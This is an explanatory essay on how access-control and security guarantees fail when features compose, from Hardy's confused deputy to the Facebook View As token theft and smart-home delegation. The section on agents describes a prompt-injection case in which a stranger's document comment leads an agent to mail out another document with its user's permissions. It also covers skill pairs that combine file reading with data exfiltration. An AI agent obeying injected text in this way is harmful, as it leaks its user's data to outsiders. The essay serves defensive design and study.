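# How permission guarantees break when features compose, with lessons for AI agent sandboxes

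## What is a permission guarantee, and how can a new feature break it?

A permission guarantee is a promise that certain people or programs can, or cannot, read certain data or perform certain actions in a computer system. For example, a system might guarantee that only members of a group can open a file, or that an app can read your calendar but not change it. Engineers mostly establish these guarantees one feature at a time, as they design, build and test each feature. Users then run many features at once, and a guarantee that held for each feature alone can fail when the features are combined. Operating-system designers encountered this problem in the 1970s and telephone companies in the 1980s. It matters again for AI agents (language models that choose and carry out actions through tools), because people use agents largely to combine things that nobody designed to work together.

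### The basic terms, on one shared document

Suppose Alice writes a document on an online service and wants Bob to read it. Alice and Bob are principals, which are people, programs or agents to which a system gives permissions. The service keeps an access-control list with the document, recording what each principal may do to it. In this case, Alice may edit and Bob may read. When Bob opens the document, the service establishes who he is, finds him on the list and lets him read the document.

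Alice could instead send Bob a secret link that opens the document for anyone. The long random string in the link is a bearer token, which gives its permissions to whoever holds it. If Bob pastes the link into a group chat, everyone in the chat can read the document, and the service can't distinguish them from Bob.

The link partly resembles a capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. But Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, reserve the word for references to objects inside a running system and reject the comparison with a key or a ticket. The operating system or programming language stops programs in such a system from making up references, whereas the link is safe only as long as nobody guesses or leaks the string.

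Delegation is letting another principal act with some or all of one's permissions. Alice delegates when she lets a grammar-checking add-on open her documents. Attenuation is delegating only some of one's permissions, as when Alice lets the add-on read her documents but not edit them, or open only one document.

Often Alice cannot give the add-on only some of her permissions, so it runs with all of them. It then has ambient authority, which means it only has to name a document and the service opens it because the request comes from Alice's account. The request doesn't specify on whose behalf the add-on is acting. Most programs on an ordinary Unix or Windows machine also start with all the permissions of the user who launched them.

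The guarantees so far limit who may open or change something. Others limit where information may end up afterwards. The strictest of these is noninterference, which means that changing secret inputs never changes what an outsider sees.

### Hardy's compiler

Ambient authority causes the problem in the best-known story in this field. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy calls the story "nearly true" and sets it about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

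Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Any user could run it and name a file to receive optional debugging output. The company later extended the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and store them in (SYSX)STAT, a file in the same directory. To allow this, staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to files in its home directory. That directory also held the billing records, in (SYSX)BILL. A user then named the billing file as the place for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler held the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

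Hardy looks for a line of code to blame but finds none. The compiler could have refused to write into other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could have refused to write to SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the output code, and some users might have had legitimate access to files there. It could have refused to write to the billing file, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have had to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The output code was correct until Tymshare added the license, a change made elsewhere for a sensible reason.

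Hardy's story gave the field the term "confused deputy" for a program that has more authority than its caller and is led to use that authority for the caller. The compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the license, and its programmers could not specify which one a given write should use. So the operating system let the compiler use the license's permission to write to a file that the user had named.

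Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities before opening a file. This solved the compiler's problem, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and some kinds of authority didn't involve files. Meanwhile, the rule for when a program may open a file kept growing, and it contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s when Hardy last wrote it down. Each clause that permitted something new created holes in programs that had been secure, and each restriction broke legitimate programs.

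With capabilities, the compiler would hold a reference to the statistics file and use it for statistics. The user would pass the compiler a reference to the output file, and the compiler would use it for debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file has no reference to pass, and so has no way to ask the compiler to write debugging output there.

A better access-control list would not have fully solved the problem. Tymshare could have replaced the compiler's broad license with permission to write only to the statistics file. That would have protected the billing records, but any user could still have overwritten the statistics file by naming it as the place for debugging output, and Hardy notes that this file needs protection too. The operating system would check only whether the compiler may write to the file, not whether the user who named it may. *ACLs don't*, a paper from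 HP Labs, argues more generally that access lists cannot give correct decisions once an interaction involves more than two principals, because the necessary information is lost from one message to the next. Miller and his co-authors likewise conclude that pure capability systems are much better at avoiding confused deputies and at giving each program only the permissions its task requires.

On a cryptography mailing list, Jerry Leichter complained that *Capability Myths Demolished* allows capabilities every clever extension while holding access lists to their plainest form. (Frantz (2015), in a message with the same title as the paper, quotes the complaint and concedes only "an overtone of annoyance".) Leichter has a point, since Tymshare's system call was such an extension to access lists and fixed the case at hand. According to a POSTECH (2025) lecture on computer security, lists also show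 in one place everyone who could have opened a sensitive file, while under capabilities an investigator has to search the whole system. The same lecture rates capabilities as easier for delegation. Hardy's story is a strong argument for keeping the name of a thing together with the permission to use it. It is a weaker argument that doing so makes combinations safe in general, because permission guarantees also break where no program exceeds its caller's authority.

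### Features that interact

Telephone engineers have the longest record of such cases. Computer-controlled switches arrived in the 1960s and let telephone companies sell customers additions to the basic call (Zave, 1999, *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*). Each addition was a feature, an increment of functionality with its own purpose. The system can then be described as B + F1 + F2 + F3 and so on, where B is the basic service and each F is a feature. The difficulty comes from feature interactions, which are behaviours that appear only when two or more features are combined.

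In the standard example, a phone customer has both call waiting and call forwarding on busy, and a second call comes in during a conversation. Call waiting should alert the customer to the new call, but forwarding should send it elsewhere. The switch can do only one, so one feature does not work as described. According to *Feature interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2002), such failures arose because different developers added features at different times and usually tested them in isolation. By the end of the 1980s the industry had recognised this as a general problem, and regular workshops on it began in 1992.

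The number of cases was part of the problem. *Service Interaction Strategies for the Intelligent Network* (Bell Labs, 1989) advised working out how a new service should behave with each existing feature. *Making a Simple Interface Complex* (Griffeth, 1996) considers eight common telephone features, which make 28 pairs. Twenty of those pairs had specified interactions, 37 in all. Checking every combination would be harder than checking pairs, because eight optional features can be switched on or off in 256 ways.

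Most of these interactions were nuisances, but some broke permission guarantees. *Maintaining Telephone Switching Software Requirements* (Bredereke, 2002) describes originating call screening, which lets parents block calls from the family telephone to certain numbers. If the line also has call forwarding, a child can forward the family's number to a blocked one and then call the family's number. Screening allows the call because the family's number isn't blocked, and forwarding connects it to the blocked number.

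Bredereke shows that running forwarding first also fails. If someone has blocked long-distance calls and forwards their telephone to a friend's house in the next town, the screening feature blocks every incoming call. Neither order works because forwarding changes what "the called user" means. Screening relies on the old meaning, in which the number dialled belongs to the telephone that rings. Bredereke proposes redefining every feature that relies on the term so that it uses the extended meaning.

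Zave insists that many feature interactions are helpful, and that whether one is good or bad often depends on what the customer wanted. This is usually easier to judge when a permission guarantee is at stake, as long as someone has written the guarantee down, because the interaction can be checked against it.

### The forwarded e-mail

Robert Hall of AT&T Labs found the same pattern in electronic mail, and one of his examples has become a standard test case. *Feature-Aware Verification* (Apel, Speidel and colleagues, 2011) presents it as program code, with a basic mail client and three added features. Encrypt locks outgoing messages with the receiver's public key, if the client has that key. (Anyone can lock a message with a public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can unlock it.) Decrypt unlocks incoming messages. Forward sends incoming messages on to another address.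 Encrypt is supposed to guarantee that a message that started out encrypted never crosses the network in plain text.

Now let Alice write to Bob, who is away and has set his mail to go to Carol.

1. Alice's client has Bob's public key, so Encrypt locks the message and sends it.
2. The message reaches Bob's client, and Decrypt unlocks it.
3. Forward takes the readable message and gives it to the client's outgoing-mail function, addressed to Carol.
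4. Encrypt runs on this outgoing message as on any other. Bob's client has no public key for Carol, so Encrypt leaves the message as it is, and it crosses the network in plain text.

The promise is broken, but it is hard to say which feature broke it. Encrypt encrypted every message for which it had a key. It could refuse to send any others, but then nobody could write to a person without a key. Decrypt gave Bob readable mail, as intended. Forward sent on what it received. Its code does not mention encryption, but *Verifying Cross-Cutting Features as Open Systems* (Li, Krishnamurthi and Fisler, 2002) states that this omission "is not a design error", because encryption is not part of forwarding.

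Encrypt's guarantee failed because it depended on the assumption that a message stops travelling once it reaches its addressee. As long as that is true, unlocking the message on Bob's machine exposes nothing to the network. Forward made the assumption false, but its developer had no reason to know of the assumption, and Encrypt's developer had no reason to state it.

Changing the order does not help either. If Forward runs before Decrypt, Carol receives a message encrypted with Bob's key and cannot read it. Apel and colleagues found a fault of this kind, which Hall had not documented, in their own implementation.

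If Bob's client does have Carol's key, the message travels encrypted all the way to her. Hall's promise holds, because it covers only eavesdroppers on the network, but Carol still reads something that Alice wrote for Bob. This counts as a failure if the mail system promised Alice control over the message's audience, meaning everyone who can read it now or later.

*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) acknowledges that a given interaction can usually be blamed on specifications too weak to anticipate it, but adds that the general problem is much bigger. Apel and colleagues agree that one could remove the fault by specifying or building these mail features differently. But they worry that if every feature's specification has to account for every other feature, the system becomes unmanageable as it grows, and no specification can mention features that do not exist yet. They show that the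 promise can be specified without mentioning forwarding. The rule is to record whether each message is encrypted when it arrives, and to raise an error if an encrypted message later leaves in plain text. This catches the leak, though somebody has to check the rule against the combined program.

*Feature interaction* (Nhlabatsi, Laney and Nuseibeh, 2008) describes the general case. Feature S1 meets requirement R1 in context W1, and feature S2 meets requirement R2 in context W2. Designers expect the two features running together to meet both requirements, but they may not when the contexts overlap, as they do when both features act on the mail leaving Bob's machine.

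Nhlabatsi and colleagues use a counterexample from Hall to show that even this scheme is incomplete. Someone's automatic holiday reply goes to a mailing list, which distributes it to all members, including that person, and this triggers another reply, without end. Both features meet their own requirements, but together they break a requirement of the whole system, that there be no endless loops. A permission guarantee can break in the same way. In an example from Zave, Bob corresponds with Alice anonymously through a remailer, a service that hides his address, until his automatic holiday reply goes directly to her from his real address.

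### Composition failures, bug chains and broken parts

It helps to keep three kinds of security failure apart, because they call for different repairs.

In a composition failure, such as the forwarded e-mail, each part meets its own specification but the combination breaks a guarantee. Testing the parts separately, however thoroughly, will not reveal the failure. The repair has to change how the parts fit together or what they guarantee.

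In a bug chain, several parts each have a small fault, and the faults do serious harm only in combination. The 2018 theft of Facebook access tokens, for example, depended on three bugs at once. Testing the parts separately can help here, because fixing any one necessary fault breaks the chain. But a team may see no harm in its own small fault and put off fixing it.

A single broken part can break a guarantee by itself. If Encrypt had used a key that anyone could guess, the promise to Alice would have failed even without forwarding. Such flaws are common and can be serious, but composition doesn't cause them.

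Some failures are hard to classify. Hardy's compiler looks like a composition failure, since the output code and the license each worked as designed. But a strict reviewer could also call the license too broad from the start, which would make it a small existing fault that did harm only in combination with another feature. The classification depends on what the license was specified to allow, and often nobody wrote that specification.

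### Agents as deputies

An agent works through tool calls, which are requests to outside programs to do things like read a file or send a message. The language model writes each request as text, ordinary software around the model carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as text.

Many agents reach their tools through a common standard called MCP, the Model Context Protocol. The maker of a calendar service can write one MCP server that works with any agent that supports the protocol, but the maker cannot know which other tools a user will connect alongside it. Telephone companies were in much the same position when they opened their networks to features from many suppliers. In *A feature-interaction benchmark for IN and beyond*, Cameron, Griffeth and colleagues (1993) called feature interaction a major obstacle to that plan.

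Prompt injection is text in the data an agent reads that the agent treats as an instruction. Suppose Alice's agent can read her shared documents and send mail from her account, and a stranger leaves a comment in one document asking for a copy of another. If the agent complies, it is a confused deputy because it uses the permissions of Alice's account to carry out the stranger's request. This is harder to fix than the compiler's case because the agent receives Alice's instructions and the stranger's comment as text in the same context, and nothing in the text reliably marks which words carry her authority. The compiler received the name of the output file as a separate item, so a capability could replace the name.

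A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, networks and programs the code inside it can reach. It can block Alice's agent from her payroll system. But if she wants the agent to read documents and send mail, the sandbox has to allow both, and the agent needs only those two permissions to send the stranger a copy of a document.

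## Why can secure access policies combine into an insecure one?

The forwarded e-mail leaked because of how three programs processed a message. Access lists can leak information too, without any such processing, because people who may read one another's files form chains. Gong and Qian's *The Complexity and Composability of Secure Interoperation* illustrates this with a company merger.

At a research organisation, Alice supervises a project and may read Bob's files, but Bob may not read hers. A corporation then buys the organisation. The corporation's vice president for research, Charles, has a secretary, Diana, who may read his files. After the merger, it seems natural to let Charles read Alice's project papers. But if someone also lets Bob use Diana's filing cabinet, he can get at Alice's files indirectly, through Diana and Charles.

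### The merger as a directed graph

In a graph of these policies, each point is a person together with that person's files, and an arrow runs from each person to everyone whose files they may read. The research organisation contributes Alice → Bob, and the corporation contributes Diana → Charles. The merger adds Charles → Alice and Bob → Diana. Bob can now reach Alice's files through Bob → Diana → Charles → Alice. The four arrows form a loop, so all four people can reach everyone's files. Charles can therefore reach Diana's files, which the corporation had not allowed either.

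A path in this graph is a worst case. Bob sees Alice's papers only if copies end up in Charles's files and then in Diana's cabinet, which careful people might never allow. *The Typed Access Matrix Model* (Sandhu, 1992) explains that security analysis assumes the worst anyway because a malicious program running with Diana's permissions could change who has access without her telling it to. An agent under prompt injection could do the same.

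Gong and Qian propose two principles for joining systems:

- **Autonomy:** any access that an individual system permits must still be permitted after the systems are joined.
- **Security:** any access that an individual system does not permit must still be denied after they are joined.

Both principles cover indirect as well as direct access. New access from one system to another is allowed unless someone explicitly forbids it.

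Let system i have people Vi and arrows Ai, and let F be the set of new links between systems. The joined system has all the arrows in A1, A2 and so on, plus those in F. It is secure if, for any two people u and v in the same Vi, it has a path from u to v exactly when Ai already had one. The merger is insecure because the joined system has a path from Bob to Alice, but the research organisation did not.

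A computer can run the test quickly. Wherever there is an arrow from u to v and another from v to w, it adds an arrow from u to w, until there are none left to add. The resulting graph, called the transitive closure, shows every direct and indirect access as a single arrow. The computer then looks for arrows between two people in the same system that their own system did not allow. The running time grows at most with the cube of the number of people, so doubling the number of people makes the test take at most about eight times as long.

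### Two safe links that are unsafe together

Finding a violation is therefore easy. Deciding what to remove is harder, because a violation need not be the fault of any one link. Gong and Qian give a small example with two systems of three people each:

- In system A, a1 may read a2's files and a2 may read a3's (a1 → a2 → a3).
- In system B, likewise, b1 → b2 → b3.
- Administrators propose two links, a3 → b2 and b3 → a2.

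If they add only a3 → b2, people in A can reach some files in B, but no arrow leads back, so access within each system stays the same. Adding only b3 → a2 is harmless for the same reason. If they add both, the path a3 → b2 → b3 → a2 lets a3 reach files that system A does not let a3 read.

So whether a link is safe depends on which other links exist. An administrator who checks each proposed link against only the two original systems will approve both. Retesting the joined system before each addition prevents this, because whichever link comes first is approved and the other is refused. This retesting is fast, and it always ends with a secure system to which no more of the proposed links can safely be added. But that system may allow less sharing than it could have, since a link accepted early can rule out two others that would have allowed more.

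If the administrators instead look for the largest safe set of links, they face a problem that Gong and Qian prove is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed answer to such a problem quickly, but no known algorithm finds one in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Whether such an algorithm exists is an open question.

The proof starts from the NP-complete problem of removing as few arrows as possible from a graph so that no loops remain. Gong and Qian replace each point u in the graph with a system of two people, u1 and u2, and an arrow from u1 to u2. Arrows that pointed to u now point to u1, and arrows that left u now leave u2. Any loop through u then becomes a path from u2 back to u1, which the system forbids. Keeping the most links without a violation is therefore the same task as removing the fewest arrows to break every loop.

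Finding a nearly optimal answer is also hard. Unless NP-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a safe set within any fixed number of links of the largest one. The best answer also depends on what one wants to maximise. In the merger-like example that Gong and Qian analyse, removing one link preserves the most links, but removing two others instead preserves the most access, counting indirect access.

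These results apply to large cases of the general problem. With ten proposed links there are only 1,024 possible sets, so a computer can test them all. Gong and Qian also found a polynomial-time method for maximising access in one important special case. It requires that every system rank its members in a single order, as many military databases do, and that the proposed links form no loop. They also suggest delaying the choice between two links that are unsafe together. The system can offer both and withdraw one as soon as somebody uses the other.

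### Joining systems one at a time

Gong and Qian also found arrangements in which checking the parts is enough. Suppose one central system has links with several outer systems, which have no links with each other. The whole is then secure if and only if each outer system is secure when joined only to the centre.

This works because a path that leaves the centre for an outer system can return only from that same system. The detour involves only those two systems, so the check on that pair has already shown that the centre's own rules allow any access the detour gives. A path inside the centre can therefore replace each detour. The same argument covers paths that start in an outer system, and it extends from stars to any tree. An organisation can therefore add systems one at a time and check only the new connection.

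Checking systems in pairs can miss a violation when the links between them form a ring. Suppose one system has two people, a1 and a2, and lets a1 reach a2 but not the reverse. Two other systems have one person each, b and c, and the links between the systems are a2 → b, b → c and c → a1. Any two of the systems are secure together, but all three create the path a2 → b → c → a1, which lets a2 reach a1.

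An agent connected to several services looks like the centre of a star, but this result covers only access within each service. Alice's agent can access her documents and send mail to a stranger. Neither connection changes who can read what inside either service, so the principle of security holds, but the stranger has a path to the documents through the agent. Somebody would have to explicitly forbid the stranger's access to the documents, including indirect access, whereas the prohibitions between systems in Gong and Qian's model block only direct links. Once such a rule exists, checking each service separately with the agent is no longer enough, because the path uses both connections.

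### When users can change the permissions

Gong and Qian keep every access list fixed. On a real system, people create files, share them and withdraw permission all the time, and one change can make others possible. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied this situation in the 1970s in *On Protection in Operating Systems*.

In this model, an access matrix holds all permissions. It has a row for each subject (anything that acts, such as a running program) and a column for each object (such as a file), and each cell holds the subject's rights to the object. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) notes that access decisions still use this combination of subject, object and right. Users change the matrix through commands. A command checks that certain cells contain certain rights, then performs one or more primitive operations. The six primitive operations are entering or deleting a right, creating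 or destroying a subject, and creating or destroying an object.

In their example, Sam creates two files, Code and Data, which gives Sam the right "own" to each. Sam then uses a command that lets owners share files to allow Joe to execute Code and read Data. Before doing so, Sam might want to know whether the right to read Data could spread further. Harrison and colleagues call this the safety question: starting from a given matrix, can any sequence of commands enter a given right in a cell that did not contain it before? Sam could share the file again, so getting a useful answer requires first removing Sam and anyone Sam trusts from the matrix.

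Harrison and colleagues proved that the safety question is undecidable in general, which means that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every protection system and every starting matrix. Their proof uses Turing machines, which are simple models of a computer. A Turing machine has a finite list of internal states and a tape divided into cells. At each step it reads the symbol in one cell, writes a symbol there, and moves one cell left or right. No algorithm can tell, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever enter its final state. Harrison and colleagues show that a protection system can imitate any such machine:

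- Each cell of the tape is a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
- The symbol in a cell is a right that the subject has over itself.
- The machine's internal state is another such right, which belongs to the subject for the cell that the machine is reading.
- Each possible move is a command that checks for the current state and symbol, deletes them and enters the new ones. When the machine runs off the end of the tape, a command creates another subject.

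The right that represents the final state appears in the matrix exactly when the machine enters that state. An algorithm that could solve every case of the safety question could therefore determine whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

This proof depends on commands that can create subjects without limit. If the subjects, objects and rights were fixed, there would be finitely many possible matrices, and a program could in principle check them all. The result does not rule out proving a particular system safe, or finding an algorithm for a useful class of systems. Harrison and colleagues write that it "should not dampen the spirits of those working on operating systems verification".

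They found one decidable class themselves, in which each command performs a single primitive operation. They admit that such systems are not very realistic. Even creating a file normally takes two operations, one to create it and one to record its owner. Sandhu surveys what later researchers found, and adds a typed model in which every subject and object has a type that never changes:

| Restriction | Does an algorithm exist for the safety question? |
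|---|---|
| One primitive operation per command | Yes, but the problem is NP-complete |
| No deletion, and one condition per command | Yes |
| No deletion, and two conditions per command | No |
| Take-grant model, with a few fixed rules for passing on rights | Yes, in linear time |
| Schematic Protection Model, where types cannot create one another in a circle | Yes |
| Ternary typed matrix without deletion, in its decidable cases | Yes, in polynomial time |

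The third row is discouraging because many practical policies need commands that check two cells. Sandhu argues that typed models largely solve this problem, since useful policies rarely need types that create one another in a cycle. The ban on deletion is also less severe than it sounds, because a worst-case analysis can ignore the withdrawal of a right if the user can grant it again.

Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, reported two errors in the journal version of this work. One was in the proof that the single-operation case belongs to NP, the class of problems whose proposed answers a computer can check quickly. The proof ignored deletions, but a leak can depend on one. For example, if a subject starts with a right and the only two commands remove that right and enter it, then removing the right and entering it again counts as a leak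 under the original definition, because the subject lacked the right just before the last step. Without the deletion there is no leak. Several textbooks had reproduced the faulty proof. Tripunitara and Li gave a correct proof of the same result.

The other error was in an argument connecting two versions of the question, whether a right can leak anywhere and whether it can leak to a particular object. Tripunitara and Li found five flaws in it and gave an argument in the opposite direction, which shows that the question about a particular object is undecidable too. They also recommend a more natural definition of safety, in which "before" means "in the starting matrix". Under that definition, removing a right and restoring it is harmless, but the safety question is still undecidable.

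A similar limit applies to policies for agents. *What Can Be Enforced?*, a 2026 paper on runtime safety for agents that use tools, proves this for a policy language with two counters that rules can increase, decrease and compare with zero. No algorithm can decide, for every policy in this language, whether the policy ever forbids anything. The question is decidable for a more restricted language. Designers of policy languages for agents therefore face the same choice as designers of access matrices, between rules that can express more and rules that a computer can fully analyse.

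### Rules with several preconditions

A single arrow in Gong and Qian's graph cannot directly express a rule that requires two things at once. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) models such rules. It uses "capability" to mean anything an agent or tool can do, such as searching for flights, rather than an unforgeable reference as in Hardy's discussion. Each rule has a set of preconditions S and a set of results T, and makes everything in T available only when every capability in S is present. In Spera's example of booking a trip to Paris, an agent can book a flight only once it has both a price comparison and a visa check. Capabilities and rules of this kind form a directed hypergraph, a graph whose arrows can start from several points at once.

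The closure of a starting set A, written cl(A), is the set of all capabilities an agent can reach from A by applying the rules repeatedly. We can compute it by starting with A and repeatedly adding the results of every rule whose preconditions are all present, until nothing new appears. This always finishes, because there are finitely many capabilities and an agent never loses one it has gained. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

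Spera's main counterexample needs only three capabilities, u1, u2 and f. The capability f is forbidden, and the only rule is that u1 and u2 together give f.

- cl({u1}) = {u1}, which is safe.
- cl({u2}) = {u2}, which is safe.
- cl({u1, u2}) = {u1, u2, f}, which is unsafe.

For instance, u1 might be reading private files, u2 sending data over the network, and f sending private files to an outsider. An agent with only u1 or only u2 cannot do f, but an agent with u1 and an agent with u2 can do it together.

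Spera concludes that better component design cannot repair this failure. That is true as long as the joint rule stays in force, but designers can sometimes remove the rule, for example by running the file reader and the network tool in separate environments that cannot exchange data.

Spera measured how often joint preconditions occur in 900 records of multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks. At least one joint dependency appeared in 47.4% of the ToolBench records and 36.5% of the TaskBench records, or 42.6% overall. The ToolBench figure relies on an automatic rule for identifying dependencies, which two people checked on a tenth of the records. The same team processed both sets, and Spera says tests on two more benchmarks are still to come.

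More importantly, a joint dependency is not necessarily dangerous. The flight booking has one, and nobody would want to forbid it. The 42.6% figure measures how often tasks need several things at once, not how often the result is harmful.

Agent skills are add-on packages of instructions and scripts that users install in an agent. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined all 211,575 pairs of 651 skills that had each passed inspection. A scanner flagged 22.25% of the pairs because the two skills together had a forbidden combination of abilities, such as reading files and sending data out. People then reviewed a sample of the flagged combinations with help from language models, and the study estimated that about 18% were real risks. By that estimate, most of the flags were false alarms, but the rest still included thousands of risky pairs that inspecting each skill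 separately would have missed.

Spera describes the counterexample as the first formal proof of its kind for AI capabilities, but concedes that the underlying fact is "not a new mathematical observation". Logicians and database theorists had long worked with the same kind of rule, and security researchers had studied combinations of privileges for decades. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which also studies agents, notes that earlier work had established that secrecy properties can fail when systems are combined. Spera works for a company, Minerva CQ, and the paper states that a provisional patent covers its methods, so Spera has a commercial interest in their adoption. This doesn't affect the validity of the three-capability example, which anyone can check by hand.

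### How the two models fit together

Spera argues that this failure cannot happen in an ordinary graph, where every rule has just one precondition. Gong and Qian's links form an ordinary graph, yet two links that were safe separately were unsafe together. Both results are correct because they combine different things.

In Spera's model, the rules stay fixed and agents pool the capabilities they hold. Suppose every rule has one precondition. Then anything reachable can be reached by a path that starts from a single capability. If one agent holds the set A and another holds B, that first capability is in A or B, so the agent holding it could already follow the whole path alone. Therefore cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B), where cl(X) is the set of everything reachable from X. If neither agent can reach anything forbidden alone, pooling their capabilities doesn't let them reach it.

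Gong and Qian change the access rules themselves, because each link they add is a new arrow in the access graph. Arrows from two separate additions can then form a path that neither addition creates alone.

The merger can also be written in Spera's form by treating each access as a capability. The rule for indirect access is that if u can reach v *and* v can reach w, then u can reach w. This has two preconditions. In the example with two systems of three people, the forbidden access follows in two steps:

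1. The link a3 → b2, together with b2 → b3 from system B, gives a3 → b3.
2. That access, together with the link b3 → a2, gives a3 → a2.

The first step requires the link a3 → b2, and the second requires b3 → a2. With a fixed number of people, we can write a separate rule for every three of them. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) proves that computing such a closure is equivalent to running a program in the simplest form of Datalog, a language of if-then rules for querying databases. Harrison and colleagues' commands also have joint preconditions, but they can create new subjects, so the list of possible accesses has no end and the calculation may never finish.

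When a user installs a tool for an agent, the tool brings new capabilities and may also create new ways for existing tools to affect one another. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) models agent skills as a graph whose arrows depend on the task and the state of the session, and it assigns risk to paths through the graph rather than to single skills. A change in the task or session state can therefore create a new path without anyone installing a tool.

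It therefore makes sense to compute the closure for everything an agent has, and to recompute it after each change. The computation is fast. Spera's algorithm takes time proportional to the size of the rule set, and Wang and colleagues' checker takes less than a millisecond per installation. But their checker looks for only ten forbidden combinations and will miss any that aren't on its list. Such a list can be short if it contains only the smallest unsafe combinations, since any larger set that includes one of them is also unsafe. For example, a well-known rule against giving one agent three particular powers at once is a list with one entry.

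## What goes wrong when a token passes between features or services?

Computing a closure requires knowing what each principal can do at the start. Bearer tokens make this hard because the service that issued a token may never find out who has copied it. Most online services rely on these tokens. When Alice logs in, her browser or app receives a token from the service and sends it back with each later request, so she doesn't have to enter her password again.

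Every feature that handles tokens therefore depends on all the others to keep those tokens from the wrong people. A new Facebook feature failed to do this in July 2017, and the company found out fourteen months later.

### The Facebook preview

Facebook's "View As" feature let people see what their own profile looked like to someone else. Alice could choose Bob, for example, and check that he couldn't see her holiday photos. Facebook intended the preview only for looking. Rosen (2018), in *Security Update*, announced that attackers had used it to take over accounts, and Pedro Canahuati, a vice president of engineering, added a technical explanation the same day. He listed three bugs:

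1. The preview should not have let anyone post. But it still showed the box for wishing a friend happy birthday, and that box offered to post a video.
2. The new video uploader, introduced in July 2017, wrongly generated an access token with the permissions of Facebook's mobile app.
3. When the uploader appeared inside View As, it generated this token for the person Alice had chosen instead of for Alice.

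So the source code of Alice's preview page contained a token for Bob's account, and Alice could read it there.

Canahuati did not give the cause of the third bug, but a likely cause is that a preview has two viewers. Alice is looking at the page, but the software has to build it as though Bob were looking so that it shows the photos he would see. Code that treats Bob as the viewer will then pick the right photos but use Bob's token instead of Alice's. Call forwarding caused similar trouble for telephone engineers because "the called user" could then mean either the number dialled or the telephone that rang.

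The attackers could repeat the trick from each account they took over. In terms of closure, the bugs added a rule to Facebook's permissions that whoever controls an account can also control the accounts of that person's friends. According to *An Update on the Security Issue* (Rosen, 2018), the attackers started with accounts they already controlled and moved to friends, then to friends of friends, until they had reached about 400,000 people. They then used some of those people's friend lists to steal tokens for about 30 million people.

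Facebook had first counted almost 50 million affected accounts. It reset the tokens for all of them, and for another 40 million accounts that someone had looked up with View As in the previous year, so about 90 million people had to log in again. Of the 30 million accounts in the revised count, the attackers took names and contact details from 15 million. From another 14 million they also took details such as birth dates, recent searches and the last ten places where people had checked in. They took nothing from the remaining million. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Inquiries into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited (Token Breach)* put the total at about 29 million, which fits if the regulator left out that last million.

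One rule would have prevented the theft: no page served to one user may contain another user's token. The rule doesn't mention previews, birthdays or videos, so it would have covered an uploader that did not exist when Facebook designed View As. Software could also enforce it in one place, just before a page leaves the server, by comparing the owner of every token in the page with the person who is logged in. (It would have to use the real viewer for this, and not the simulated one.)

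The rule would not have fixed the second bug, because Alice's page could still have contained her own token with all the mobile app's permissions, far more than a video upload needs. The Irish regulator treated this as a separate failure. In December 2024 it fined Facebook's parent company €251 million, including €110 million because the tokens gave "unnecessarily broad access" to personal data. A token that only allowed video uploads might have let an attacker post as Bob, but not read his profile.

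Facebook fixed the bugs and turned off View As. In May 2019 it brought back only the version that shows how a profile looks to people who aren't friends. That version doesn't simulate a particular person, so there is no other user the software could generate a token for.

### Smart-home devices shared between companies

Facebook could cancel 90 million tokens at once because it had issued them all. When one company's service passes access to another's, no single company has issued all the tokens, so none can cancel them all.

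Each maker of smart locks or bulbs, for example, usually runs an online service, or cloud, that decides who may operate its devices. Owners don't want a separate app for every brand, so the clouds let them link accounts. An owner of Philips Hue bulbs can link them to Google Home and then let a guest control them from there. Links between online services commonly use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one service limited access to an account at another without revealing the password. Once the user approves the link, the second service issues the first a token. But this covers only the step in which Philips gives access to Google. Google then gives access to the guest, so the two companies have to agree on what happens when the guest leaves.

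*Shattered Chain of Trust* (Yuan, Jia and colleagues, 2020) reported the first systematic study of these arrangements. It found no standard protocol suited to such devices, and each vendor had built its own. The researchers built a partly automatic verification tool to look for flaws, then confirmed the flaws with working attacks. The people who could exploit them were often former delegates, such as Airbnb tenants and ex-employees. *How I Can Unlock Your Smart Door* (Yuan, 2021) gave totals of ten clouds and five serious vulnerabilities. Yuan attributed much of the trouble to "one cloud unwittingly violating the other's security operations and assumptions".

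One of the flaws involved the device IDs of SmartThings, another smart-home cloud. SmartThings relied on these IDs staying secret, because anyone who knew one could impersonate the device. Google Home treated them as ordinary labels and disclosed them to people with whom an owner had shared a device. A guest could therefore impersonate a sensor and trigger other devices, such as a lock, even after losing access. The ID was in effect a bearer token, but Google had no reason to handle it as one. SmartThings deployed a fix.

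This is a composition failure in the strict sense, since it was reasonable for Google to show a label and for SmartThings to rely on a secret. Another of the five looks more like a flaw in one component, because a person whose access the owner had revoked could regain it through Philips Hue's own delegation interface.

Withdrawing access still causes problems. Fang, Liu and Xing (2026), in *Towards Tackling Application Logic Flaws through Autonomous Formal-Logic Modeling and Automated Reasoning*, used language models to turn written descriptions of device protocols into formal models. A program then searched those models exhaustively for violations. They found 30 previously unknown flaws at 23 vendors and confirmed all of them on real devices. Most of the flaw types concern how a device first gets an owner, but one comes from combining two ways of sharing.

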